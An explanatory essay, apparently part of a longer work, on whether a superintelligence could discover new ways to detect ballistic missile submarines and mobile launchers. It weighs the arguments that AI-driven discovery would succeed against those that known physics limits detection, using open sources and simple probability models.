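# Could a superintelligence discover new ways to detect hidden nuclear forces?

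## How nuclear forces hide and what a finder would have to do

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat works only if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate with devastating force, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to remove that ability by destroying all, or nearly all, of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, wrote that deterrence had depended for decades on such a strike being impossible, and argued that better technology was making it more feasible. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018), in *New Era or New Error?*, continued the debate in the same journal.

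A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including scientific research. It might use an effect or instrument that nobody has anticipated to find weapons that no navy or intelligence service can find today. Some people think this is likely, while others think physicists already understand the relevant effects well and have little left to discover. A third view is that a superintelligence could find hidden weapons without new discoveries, by making better use of the signals that sensors already collect.

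Finding weapons is one of several ways to defeat a second strike. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani listed two more: cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, and shooting down the missiles in flight. Those raise separate problems, so this section covers only weapons that survive because the enemy cannot find them in time.

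### Hardness, warning, movement, concealment

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile. It relies on its strength to survive an attack. Satellites routinely photograph silos, so their owners make little attempt to hide them, and an attacker has to land a warhead close enough to wreck the structure. Missiles that release several warheads, each with its own target, have made this easier. One such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

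Silo forces therefore depend on warning too. Their owners plan to detect an attack and launch before the incoming missiles land. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is building a system to launch on warning as well. The US Department of Defense says China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

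Bombers on the ground are soft targets. They also depend on warning, because their crews have to get them airborne before the warheads arrive.

Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving. An attacker who knew where one was this morning may not know where it is now, and between moves the crew can park it in a tunnel or under netting.

Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered, can stay under water for months, and rely on concealment. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French SSBN in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard these boats are to detect, even for each other. American SSBNs patrol largely alone and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", waters near home that their ships, aircraft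 and air defences can guard. Russia's bastions are the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's are the South China Sea and probably the Yellow Sea. The main difficulty in finding American SSBNs is the size of the search area. The bastions are smaller, but Russia and China will shoot at anyone searching them.

The nine nuclear-armed states mix these methods very differently. The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026.

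| State | Missiles on land | Submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 SSBNs | 65 heavy bombers, plus fighters |
| Russia | 324 long-range missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers | 13 SSBNs | 60 heavy bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| China | 775 launchers, in silos and mobile | 6 SSBNs | 20 bombers |
| France | none | 4 SSBNs | 50 fighters |
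| United Kingdom | none | 4 SSBNs | none yet |
| India | 88 launchers | 4 SSBNs launched, perhaps 3 operational | 48 |
| Pakistan | 126 launchers | none operational | 36 |
| Israel | 50 launchers | 5 diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | about 50 |
| North Korea | several types, numbers uncertain | none operational | none listed |

China's total includes 300 launchers for a missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and only about a third of those launchers have a nuclear role. Launcher counts can also overstate a force's readiness, because China and Pakistan keep most or all of their warheads in storage, apart from the missiles.

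Britain's deterrent rests wholly on submarines, at least one of which is always at sea with about 40 warheads. A method that exposed submarines would therefore leave Britain with no hidden nuclear weapons, but would not affect Pakistan's present force. The United States has no mobile land-based launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, attributed this to politics in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven past their towns.

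### The finder's chain

To destroy a hidden weapon, the finder has to detect something, classify it as the weapon, locate it precisely, track it and strike it, and the attack fails if any of these steps fails.

Detection starts from a signature, a measurable trace that an object leaves in its surroundings, such as sound, magnetism, heat or a wake. Sensors also pick up background noise, which at sea comes from waves, marine life and merchant ships. The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the signature relative to this noise. The finder has to choose a threshold above which a reading counts as a contact. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are detections reported where there is no target, but makes the search miss more real submarines.

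False alarms matter so much because submarines are rare and the ocean is large. Take a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres and divide it into cells of 100 square kilometres, which makes 100,000 cells. Put one submarine in one of them. Suppose the sensor wrongly flags only one empty cell in 1,000, which sounds like a good sensor. Each look across the area then produces about 100 false contacts for the one real submarine. Even if the sensor never misses, any given contact has only about a 1% chance of being the boat. (Ten submarines in the same water would improve the odds to about one in eleven.)

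Raising the threshold makes the sensor miss the submarine more often. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and the submarine's signature is four times as strong as the noise's standard deviation, its typical swing. A threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations flags one empty cell in 1,000 and catches the submarine on about 82% of looks. Cutting the 100 false contacts per look to one requires a threshold of about 4.3, which lowers the catch rate to about 40%. If the signature were twice as strong, the finder could have one false contact per look and almost never miss the submarine. In this model, measuring the original signature with half the noise would help just as much.

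If a second look's errors were independent of the first's, it would clear nearly all of the 100 false contacts. But whatever triggered the sensor the first time, such as a wreck, may well trigger it again. The real submarine may also have left by then, since at five knots it crosses a ten-kilometre cell in little more than an hour.

The sensor also has to come within range in the first place. Let T be the time that one complete sweep of the area takes. Against a stationary target, a perfect sensor would succeed by time T. A moving submarine can slip into water that the searcher has already covered, even if its captain has no idea that anyone is looking. The standard formula for random search gives the chance of having met it by time t as

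P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

After the time needed for one sweep, the chance of detection is 63%. It reaches 95% after three times as long and 99% after about 4.6 times as long, but it never reaches 100%, which is why Stefanick calls the search for SSBNs irreducibly random. The formula applies to a sensor that has to travel. It would not apply to a system that watched the whole ocean at once, but that system would still produce false alarms.

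Next the finder has to classify the contact. It could be a merchant ship, a whale, an attack submarine or a decoy playing a recording of a real SSBN. In shallow water, classification gets harder with distance because the sea filters out the high frequencies that help distinguish one source from another.

Locating a vessel is a separate task from detecting it. Passive sonar, which listens for a vessel's sound without emitting any of its own, gives the direction of the source and at best a rough distance. To get a position, the listener has to manoeuvre or compare bearings with a second listener.

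Tracking a submarine means joining successive contacts into a path. Between contacts, the area in which the submarine could be keeps growing. At five knots, that area is about 270 square kilometres after an hour and about 155,000 after a day. That is only about 1.5% of the 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area, but it still leaves some 1,550 cells to search again. False alarms make tracking harder, because a tracking program can string several of them into a plausible path that belongs to no submarine. Stefanick reports that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. He adds that the threshold depends on the particular sensors, waters and targets, so there is no general figure. This limit would apply to an AI too, and past it the finder would need better data, not more analysis of the same poor data.

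After finding a target, an attacker would still have to hit it before it moved too far. During a 30-minute missile flight, a submarine at five knots can move more than four and a half kilometres in any direction. A launcher at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres away, depending on the roads. In published models of attacks on mobile launchers, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where the target could be, so each doubling of the distance it might have gone requires up to four times as many warheads. An attack submarine already trailing an SSBN can fire a torpedo at short range, but this requires one trailing submarine for every target.

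### All at once, and without a rehearsal

The finder has to complete this chain for every hidden weapon at about the same time, because the other side will know from the first explosions that war has begun and can then fire its surviving weapons. Destroying the government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the captain concludes that the country has been destroyed.

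A disarming strike fails if even one submarine survives. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. That looks high for present American practice, since Kristensen and Korda's estimates of 20 missiles per boat and four or five warheads per missile give a total of 80 to 100. The lower figure changes little for the attacker. Suppose ten SSBNs are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker needs a nearly 99% chance against each boat, and it must also destroy the silos, bombers and mobile launchers.

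An attacker chooses when to strike, so one that tracks submarines only intermittently could wait for a day when it had every submarine in view. Waiting would not help with weapons that miss or tracks that were false from the start.

The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation. Navies can practise the early steps on real targets, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalling that his command "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and had an attack submarine on those at sea. That is a serious precedent for the finder, because an entire regional force was under watch for a time. But nobody can fire on the submarines as a test, and no exercise can show that the simultaneous strike would work.

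### New law, unexploited effect, new instrument

Winter-Levy distinguished two ways AI might find submarines. It could extend what navies already do, such as fusing data from many sensors, or it could invent methods that nobody can anticipate now. The second way covers three different kinds of discovery, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

A new law of physics might, for example, involve a particle that no experiment has detected, that submarine reactors emit in large numbers, and that can cross an ocean yet be caught by a detector of practical size. Nobody can calculate such a detector's range, because the law it would depend on is unknown.

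An unexploited effect is a consequence of known laws that nobody has used for detection. The disturbance that a submerged submarine leaves at the surface comes close to being one. Ordinary fluid mechanics explains it, and synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes from a moving aircraft or satellite into a detailed image, can detect it in some conditions. Stefanick finds no available evidence that this works reliably for searching the open ocean when an SSBN is deep and slow. A discovery of this kind would be a trace that everyone had overlooked, or a way to make a neglected one usable.

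A new instrument could detect a known signature better. Magnetic anomaly detection finds a submarine by the small distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, typically from about a kilometre away. Some developers of quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through the behaviour of atoms or superconducting circuits, claim a range of six kilometres. Even at that range, and ignoring the submarine's depth, one sensor would cover about 113 square kilometres at a time, roughly 1/100,000 of a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres.

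## The argument that a superintelligence would find a way

According to the discovery argument, a superintelligence would probably find a detection method nobody has thought of. People who hold this view can accept that no country today can locate all of another's missile submarines, because they think today's sensors are a poor guide to the ones a superintelligence would use.

Most of the people who make this case work on AI rather than submarines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would likely let one state destroy another's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. The idea that a large enough lead in AI would let one state overpower all the others is now common in AI policy, and Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*,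 credits Aschenbrenner with much of its influence.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The best-known list of weapons that a superintelligence might produce is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The list includes a "transparent ocean" that would reveal where nuclear submarines are, and AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher. It ends with "unknown unknowns", weapons beyond today's foresight. This last entry is the purest form of the discovery argument, because a method that depends on something nobody has conceived will be missing from every expert's list whether or not it is possible.

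Hendrycks has been more tentative in conversation. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying on its podcast, "Maybe they'd come up with a new advance". His two examples were transparent oceans and missile defence.

The three co-authors also recount how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The co-authors use the story to compare AI with nuclear technology, but it also applies to detecting hidden submarines. One of the field's leading experts was wrong about what physics allowed, and Szilard saw this without a new experiment. Making the chain reaction work, however, depended on the fission of uranium, which chemists discovered by experiment only in 1938.

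The argument gains strength from numbers, since the finder needs only one method to succeed. Suppose there are n effects that nobody has considered and each has a chance p of being usable. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 50 such effects, this comes to 64% if each has a 2% chance and 5% if each has a 0.1% chance. None of these writers estimates n or p. The formula also assumes that the effects fail independently, which is doubtful because seawater that absorbs one kind of signal may absorb others.

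Experts have long listed possible ways to detect hidden forces. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* draws on a 1972 CIA study of speculative ways to find submarines, and considers wakes, turbulence, heat, magnetism, gravity and neutrinos, which are particles that reactors emit and that pass through almost everything. Physicists already knew about all of these in 1972. A sceptic can conclude that the list is nearly complete, but a supporter of the discovery argument can answer that people have been studying the same effects for fifty years.

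### Decades of research in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the kind of workforce that would search for new detection methods. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He adds that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans. The thought experiment concerns the risks of AI in general, so it does not suggest that any one kind of discovery is more likely than another. Amodei also makes his forecast conditional, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He expects AI to be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years if the current exponential progress continues, "which is not certain".

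The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, first published on Substack, applies the same idea to weapons. It predicts that the American government will automate military research and so leap "several years, decades, or centuries up the tech tree" relative to its rivals.

Faster thinking shortens a research programme only to the extent that thinking is what holds it up. Pimpale makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction f of the work is thinking, and AI does that part s times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

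1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people would shorten a 30-year programme to a little over three years if thinking took up 90% of the time. If building equipment and waiting for results at sea took up half of the time, the programme would still take about 15 years.

The claim that a superintelligence could do decades of work in a few years therefore assumes that detection research is mostly thinking. Pimpale thinks this is true of signal processing and of some physics that can be done largely by simulation. He expects much smaller gains wherever engineers have to build something, test it and build it again. The argument depends heavily on how many such tests a completely new effect would need, and on whether a state could hide them.

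### Room for an overlooked trace

A submarine cannot avoid disturbing the sea. Pimpale notes that even a slow boat hundreds of metres down displaces water, stirs it with its propeller and warms it with its reactor. He calls wakes, turbulence and heat "highly promising" for detecting submarines, because progress depends mostly on improving signal processing and understanding the ocean better, and he thinks AI could automate both. The discovery argument can build on this, because the hull also moves through layers of water that differ in temperature and saltiness, and through a great deal of marine life. Any lasting change to these is a possible signature, and nobody has checked them all. But the argument doesn't establish how strong these traces are, and they may be far too faint to measure.

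Pimpale describes how exhaust could reveal launchers on land, though no state has said it uses this method. Metal mesh can hide a launcher from radar and cloth can hide it from cameras, but its exhaust would leak through both. A satellite could shine laser light at two nearby frequencies, one of which the exhaust gas absorbs, and compare how much of each comes back. Researchers already measure methane this way. Picking out a single vehicle from orbit would take much stronger lasers and more sensitive detectors, and Pimpale considers developing them a good task for AI-driven research.

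Detecting a launcher's exhaust by satellite would use an effect that has not yet been exploited, but Pimpale concedes that the satellite could not easily tell that exhaust from another heavy lorry's. The defender could therefore drive other lorries through the same tunnels as decoys.

His most speculative candidate is neutrino detection. Certain quantum effects might make neutrino detectors small enough to be practical for finding submarines. He calls this a "wildcard" and says nobody yet knows whether it is physically possible.

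### A lead that rivals cannot close

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the intercontinental missile because each improvement came slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had acquired fully developed missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. By this argument, superintelligence could bring a similarly sudden advance.

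Pimpale thinks a state with a sufficient lead in AI-driven research could plausibly set up the surveillance it needed to find submarines in two to four years. The other side would need at least five to seven years to bring a new submarine into service, even with AI doing almost all of the design. That comparison favours the side searching for submarines, but building a new one is the slowest response available. Pimpale also lists sailing deeper, sailing slower and using decoys as counters to wake detection, and a navy could order the first two immediately.

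The timing is worse for the finder on land. Pimpale estimates that a defender could cover its patrol roads within months, but expects new satellites to take at least a year or two. This is why he puts so much value on developing the satellites in secret.

The size of the lead matters too. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If it stayed there, Chinese researchers would have AI capable of the same discovery well before the Americans finished a system that takes two to four years to build. He thinks the lead could widen, because a stronger AI speeds up work on its successor. Even so, the Second Strike essay answers "Probably not" to whether the United States could undermine China's deterrent, mainly because China has AI of its own. Russia has almost no capacity to compete in AI, and the essay describes it as more vulnerable in the long run, chiefly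 through economic decline. The smaller nuclear states have fewer warheads and would be easier to disarm.

### Who claims what

These writers expect different kinds of discovery, and those who go into the most detail expect the least from discovery. The table omits Amodei because his passages above are about the research workforce, not any particular way of finding weapons.

| Work | What would expose the forces | Kind of discovery | Support | Confidence |
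|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Better sensor networks and analysis, for submarines and launchers | New instruments | Asserted in a few sentences | "Likely" for destroying the deterrent, "could" for finding submarines |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A transparent ocean, AI that pinpoints launchers, "unknown unknowns" | Any kind | Asserted | "Might" for launchers |
| Pimpale | Many known signatures combined, with neutrinos as a wildcard | Mostly new instruments, plus one possible unexploited effect | Argued at length | "Could plausibly", given a sufficient lead |
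| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Satellites that map wakes, or huge numbers of sensors | An unexploited effect, or more sensors | Argued briefly | "Low credence" that finding and destroying the weapons would be enough alone |

None of them gives a numerical probability. Only the "unknown unknowns" leave room for a new law of physics, and by their nature they come with no mechanism to check. Aschenbrenner writes that "no godlike advances are necessary", and Pimpale that there are no "silver-bullet technologies" for finding submarines. Their main case is closer to the accumulation argument, that better use of known signatures could be enough. Pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, does not assume a superintelligence, only AI that can do most programming and nearly all routine office work.

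The low credence in the Second Strike essay is notable because its writer assumes superintelligence. The writer thinks a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. Defenders can buy camouflage and decoys cheaply. Even if the attacker knew roughly where the submarines were, it would have to use a limited stock of warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying them.

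### The four premises

For a superintelligence to expose hidden nuclear forces through a discovery, four things have to be true.

1. An exploitable effect exists. Hidden submarines or launchers leave some trace, which nobody now uses, that a sensor could pick out from the background at a useful distance.
2. The superintelligence can find it. It can identify the effect and confirm that it works, using the data and experiments available to it.
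3. Its owner can build the system at scale. That means enough sensors to cover the places where the weapons might be, and tracking good enough to aim at them.
4. The system works before the hider reacts. It locates the weapons while the other side still has the forces and habits that it exposes.

Premise 1 differs from the rest because greater intelligence cannot make it true. A more capable AI would be better at finding an effect, designing the sensors and outpacing a rival, so a large enough lead might make all the other premises true. But if no effect exists, a superintelligence could only find that out sooner. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of the discovery argument comes down to this premise, which supporters discuss the least.

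The argument also needs all four premises to hold. If someone gives each of them a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Every step can therefore be reasonable while the conclusion remains less likely than not. Hendrycks and colleagues need only the weaker claim that such a breakthrough is possible, because they are warning that fear of one could push a rival into sabotage or a preventive attack.

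*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most support to premise 3. It argues that expense has protected deterrence more than physics has, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. Pimpale points to the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and another 21–22% on overheads such as finance, legal work and compliance. AI could do much of the work in both categories.

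But even if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to make and launch their products, which accounts for 31–51% of their current spending. Their costs would therefore fall by a factor of about two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and bought-in parts. Pimpale expects savings there as well, because suppliers' prices also include research and testing. A star tracker, the device that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This makes a large saving believable, but does not establish a tenfold one. In his longer article he names mass production as the biggest uncertainty in finding submarines, because much of the knowledge involved is never written down and AI cannot easily learn it.

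The premises are easier to satisfy if few weapons are hidden at the time of the attack. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, so in Pimpale's surprise peacetime attack the only hidden weapons are a handful of submarines at sea. One discovery could be enough to find them. In a crisis the launchers would disperse, and the attacker would need a way to find those too. A physical effect that reveals submarines is unlikely to reveal launchers carried on trucks.

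Pimpale and the Second Strike essay also reduce what detection must achieve, by adding missile defences that would shoot down whatever the surviving forces fired. The attacker could then fail to find some submarines. But it would have to build another large system before its rivals responded, and they could hardly fail to notice it.

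## The argument that known physics leaves little to discover

Supporters of the limits argument think known physics leaves little room for a detection method nobody has thought of, so they doubt the discovery argument's first premise, that an exploitable effect exists.

The strongest version of the argument is that a superintelligence would face the same physical limits as we do on detecting submarines through seawater. A submarine's trace is useful only if it reaches a sensor, and the sea blocks most signals that could carry it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater is almost totally opaque to electromagnetic radiation, so radar, which works well against ships and aircraft, is much less useful against submarines. Sound travels farther, but only at low frequencies, and the sea distorts it.

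Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply this argument to AI. They accept that advanced AI may greatly improve sensors, but point out that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, gets through the sea. They also warn against imagining "godlike" AIs that can do anything, though they think underrating AI is the more common mistake. They are unsure whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal.

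The argument is much weaker for mobile launchers, because light and radar pass through air. Launcher crews rely on cover and movement to avoid detection, and no law of physics guarantees that these will keep working.

### Surveys of the known candidates

The most thorough recent support for this argument is Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026). Sanchez examined the technologies cited in warnings about transparent oceans and concluded that only one, AI applied to passive sonar signals, can improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) will emerge in the coming decades.

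According to his abstract for an MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez surveyed quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors and lidar, which locates objects with pulses of laser light. He used order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim to be right only to within a factor of ten or so, but that is enough when a sensor falls far short. If a sensor would need a signal 1,000 times stronger than the one it receives, it would still fail even if the estimate were off by a factor of three.

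The abstract gives two reasons for rejecting technologies, and they are not equally strong against a superintelligence. One, given for quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors, is that they do not address what currently limits detection. This can happen when most of the noise comes from the sea rather than the instrument. A more sensitive instrument then picks up more noise along with more signal, even if a superintelligence designed it.

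Sanchez rejects space-based sensors and lidar because they would need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. That is a judgement about the pace of progress, which supporters of the discovery argument expect a superintelligence to change. He also judged AI by what algorithms have achieved in the unclassified literature, which is weak evidence about an AI far better than any existing one. His list also could not have included a method that nobody has proposed.

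### Stefanick's twenty-year forecast

Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for "the next 20 years and beyond". He thinks any new sensor or algorithm will still have to work at every step from detection to tracking, amid jamming and decoys. He also expects the United States and its allies to improve their sensors as China and Russia do. Each navy can install new equipment more easily near its own coast, where it helps protect its SSBNs, than in distant waters, where it would threaten an enemy's.

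To show the scale of the problem, he imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five Russian or Chinese SSBNs in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. The assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the bastion each SSBN is in and send two boats after each one. Every boat detects any SSBN within 10 kilometres, never raises a false alarm, and searches unopposed at 10 kilometres an hour. Finding all five would take 63 days if the SSBNs stayed still. If they moved at a few kilometres an hour, it would take about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding all five in that time would be about 77%.

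These times depend on the speed of the hunters as well as the physics of detection. Suppose someone discovered a sensor that also reached 10 kilometres to each side but worked from an aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour. Ten such aircraft could sweep the whole bastion in about 25 hours, if they survived its air defences. Stefanick's estimate shows how much a discovery would have to improve on current methods, but it cannot rule one out.

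His points about signal processing are harder to answer. Using a longer line of underwater microphones or listening for longer helps separate a faint sound from noise, but sound fluctuates as it travels through the sea, which limits the gain from either. Stefanick doubts that better processing can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, and he reports that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite improvements in sonar.

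His argument about parallel progress would be weaker if only one state had a superintelligence, since that state's sensors might be years ahead of its rivals'. He also accepts that better hull design can do little about the wake of a 170-metre submarine, even when it moves at only a few knots.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani cited this forecast on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but Winter-Levy set aside "things that we can't anticipate in advance". When the interviewer asked about extremely rapid AI progress, he said that powerful AI would not be able to "evade the laws of physics". He also mentioned an argument by the RAND researcher Edward Geist that some of these problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, but was not sure he would go that far. He then argued that even if the technical obstacles disappeared, political and institutional ones would remain. Their case against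 an unforeseen method therefore depends mostly on how much the laws of physics rule out.

### Could there be an unknown force?

The physicist Sean Carroll has used established physics to argue against souls and psychic powers. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) quotes his claim that a non-physical mind acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics" and treats it as an exaggeration, suggesting that physicists would be startled to hear that some of their standard theorems were at stake. The criticism is fair, because a new force could add to existing physics without overturning it.

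The case against a force that reveals submarines requires only that physicists have tested how ordinary matter behaves thoroughly enough that they would have noticed such a force, which is a more modest claim than Carroll's. The lecture *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers* describes current theory as a "remarkably complete and accurate description of the basic interactions of ordinary matter".

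Submarines and detectors are both made of ordinary matter. To reveal a submarine, an unknown force or particle would have to come from the matter in the boat, cross kilometres of sea, and affect the matter in the detector. Anything that can do this should also show up in experiments, where the source is much closer to the detector.

If submarine reactors emitted an undiscovered particle, its intensity would fall with the square of the distance, so a detector 25 metres from a reactor would receive a million times as many of these particles as one 25 kilometres away. Absorption by the sea would make the difference larger. Physicists have run sensitive detectors within tens of metres of power reactors, which are more powerful than a submarine's. If a similar detector could pick out a submarine at 25 kilometres, the ones near power reactors would have recorded an enormous unexplained signal.

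A new long-range force has a similar problem. Physicists have compared very precisely how objects made of different materials fall and have found no sign of such a force, even one far weaker than gravity. Gravity is already a poor way to find submarines, and Stefanick sees no distinct advantage in it over magnetic sensors.

Physicists expect to find new particles, including whatever makes up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. Detectors register only the things they respond to, so a superintelligence might design one that catches a particle all existing detectors miss. But dark matter has been hard to find because it hardly interacts with ordinary matter, if at all, except through gravity, and that would also make it nearly useless for finding a submarine. A new physical law that exposed submarines is not strictly impossible, but it would need to have gone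 unnoticed in every experiment while still producing a usable signal at a far greater distance than in those experiments.

### Known laws, unknown consequences

This reasoning applies much less to unexploited effects, which need no new law. The same lecture that praises the completeness of current theory adds that no one will ever be able to derive from the laws of physics the mechanism of the cell cycle, by which cells grow and divide. Cells obey those laws, but biologists had to study cells to discover how they work.

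Scientists also know the laws that govern moving water, heat and chemical reactions in the sea, but nobody can use them to list everything that a passing submarine does to the water. A superintelligence might notice an effect that oceanographers had missed, even if the known laws are correct.

Known laws still limit how a signal from an effect can reach a sensor. It has to travel through sound, light or another electromagnetic wave, a magnetic or electric field, gravity, particles, or the water itself and whatever it carries. An overlooked effect might produce an unfamiliar pattern in one of these carriers, but it could not travel through an unknown carrier unless the laws were incomplete. Physicists can calculate how quickly each carrier weakens in the sea, and so rule out many effects that nobody has yet identified.

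The main gap in this argument is that a submarine might leave a trace that stays in place. A sensor could go to such a trace, so the signal need not cross kilometres of sea. At five knots a submarine travels about 220 kilometres in a day. If its passage changed the water for a day, a searcher could look for a line 220 kilometres long instead of a hull 170 metres long. Whether any such change lasts long enough and stands out from the sea's natural variation has to be measured, because knowing the underlying laws does not settle it.

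### A detector called MAGIC

The novelist Joe Buff, writing in *The Submarine Review*, imagined a technology called MAGIC that could detect submarines at long range despite the best stealth. He argued that however it worked, it would have to obey the laws of physics and information theory, and he listed six limits that any detector would face.

Buff pointed out that breakthroughs such as sonar and magnetic anomaly detection had happened before, and he did not argue that MAGIC is impossible. He argued that the limits he described would restrict the area it could cover and its reliability there. In his thought experiment, he therefore grants the first premise of the discovery argument and mostly challenges the third, that the finder can build the system at scale. Some of the limits are physical, but others depend on equipment and money, and a superintelligence might ease those.

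| Buff's limit | What physics fixes | What better engineering could change |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Signals weaken as they spread | Which signal to use, and the path it takes |
| Resolution | A sensor of a given size blurs fine detail | The effective size of the sensor |
| Noise | Some information is lost for good | How well the finder models the background, and which signature it looks for |
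| Search rate | Almost nothing at this scale | The number, speed and range of the sensors |
| Delay | Faint signals take time to collect | Computing and communications |
| Cost | Nothing directly | Design, production and testing |

Attenuation is the most clearly physical of the six, but signals don't all weaken at the same rate. In Buff's example, sound spreads evenly in all directions, so a submarine's noise is 100 times weaker at ten times the distance. An active sonar echo, which travels both ways, is 10,000 times weaker. Sound trapped in a layer of the ocean spreads mostly sideways and weakens more slowly. An unknown signature would weaken at its own rate, which nobody can state in advance.

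Buff overstates the limits of resolution when he says a system cannot recognise that an object exists if it looks smaller than a certain angle. Telescopes detect stars far too small for them to resolve, because the stars are bright against a dark sky. Poor resolution makes it harder to locate a submarine or tell it from a neighbouring object, but a strong enough signal would still reveal it. Engineers can also get around an apparent limit without breaking any physical law, as they did with synthetic aperture radar, which achieves the resolution of a much larger antenna.

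Faster computers could shorten some of the delay in detecting a submarine, but not the time a sensor must spend listening. When noise is random, the signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of the listening time, so a sensor a tenth as sensitive as a good one has to listen for 100 times as long. If the good sensor needed one minute, the weaker one would need 100, and a submarine moving at five knots would travel about 15 kilometres in that time.

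The limits on search rate and cost are almost entirely practical. Buff overstates the search problem by giving the area of the oceans as several trillion square miles, when it is about 140 million. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes a stronger claim about cheap drones, that their sensors will have a short range underwater whatever physical effect they use, because the drones have limited size, weight and power and sensing in the sea is difficult. That is persuasive for known effects, but it assumes that no unknown effect would allow a longer range, which is what the limits argument needs to prove.

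Stefanick points out that if underwater drones took turns trailing an SSBN, each would have to call the next without giving itself away, so the number needed would depend on how far they can communicate covertly. Even with a generous communication range of 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. A sensor with ten times the range would not change that number.

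## How fast a submarine's traces fade in the sea

Known physics determines how quickly most of a submarine's signatures weaken with distance. Some weaken only because they spread out, so their strength falls with a power of the distance. A signature that falls with the cube of the distance, for example, is eight times weaker at twice the range. Others weaken because the water absorbs them, and each extra kilometre removes the same fraction of what is left. If one kilometre cuts such a signal to a thousandth, three kilometres cut it to a billionth. Engineers can rarely make up for a loss that large, though they can often make up for a factor of eight.

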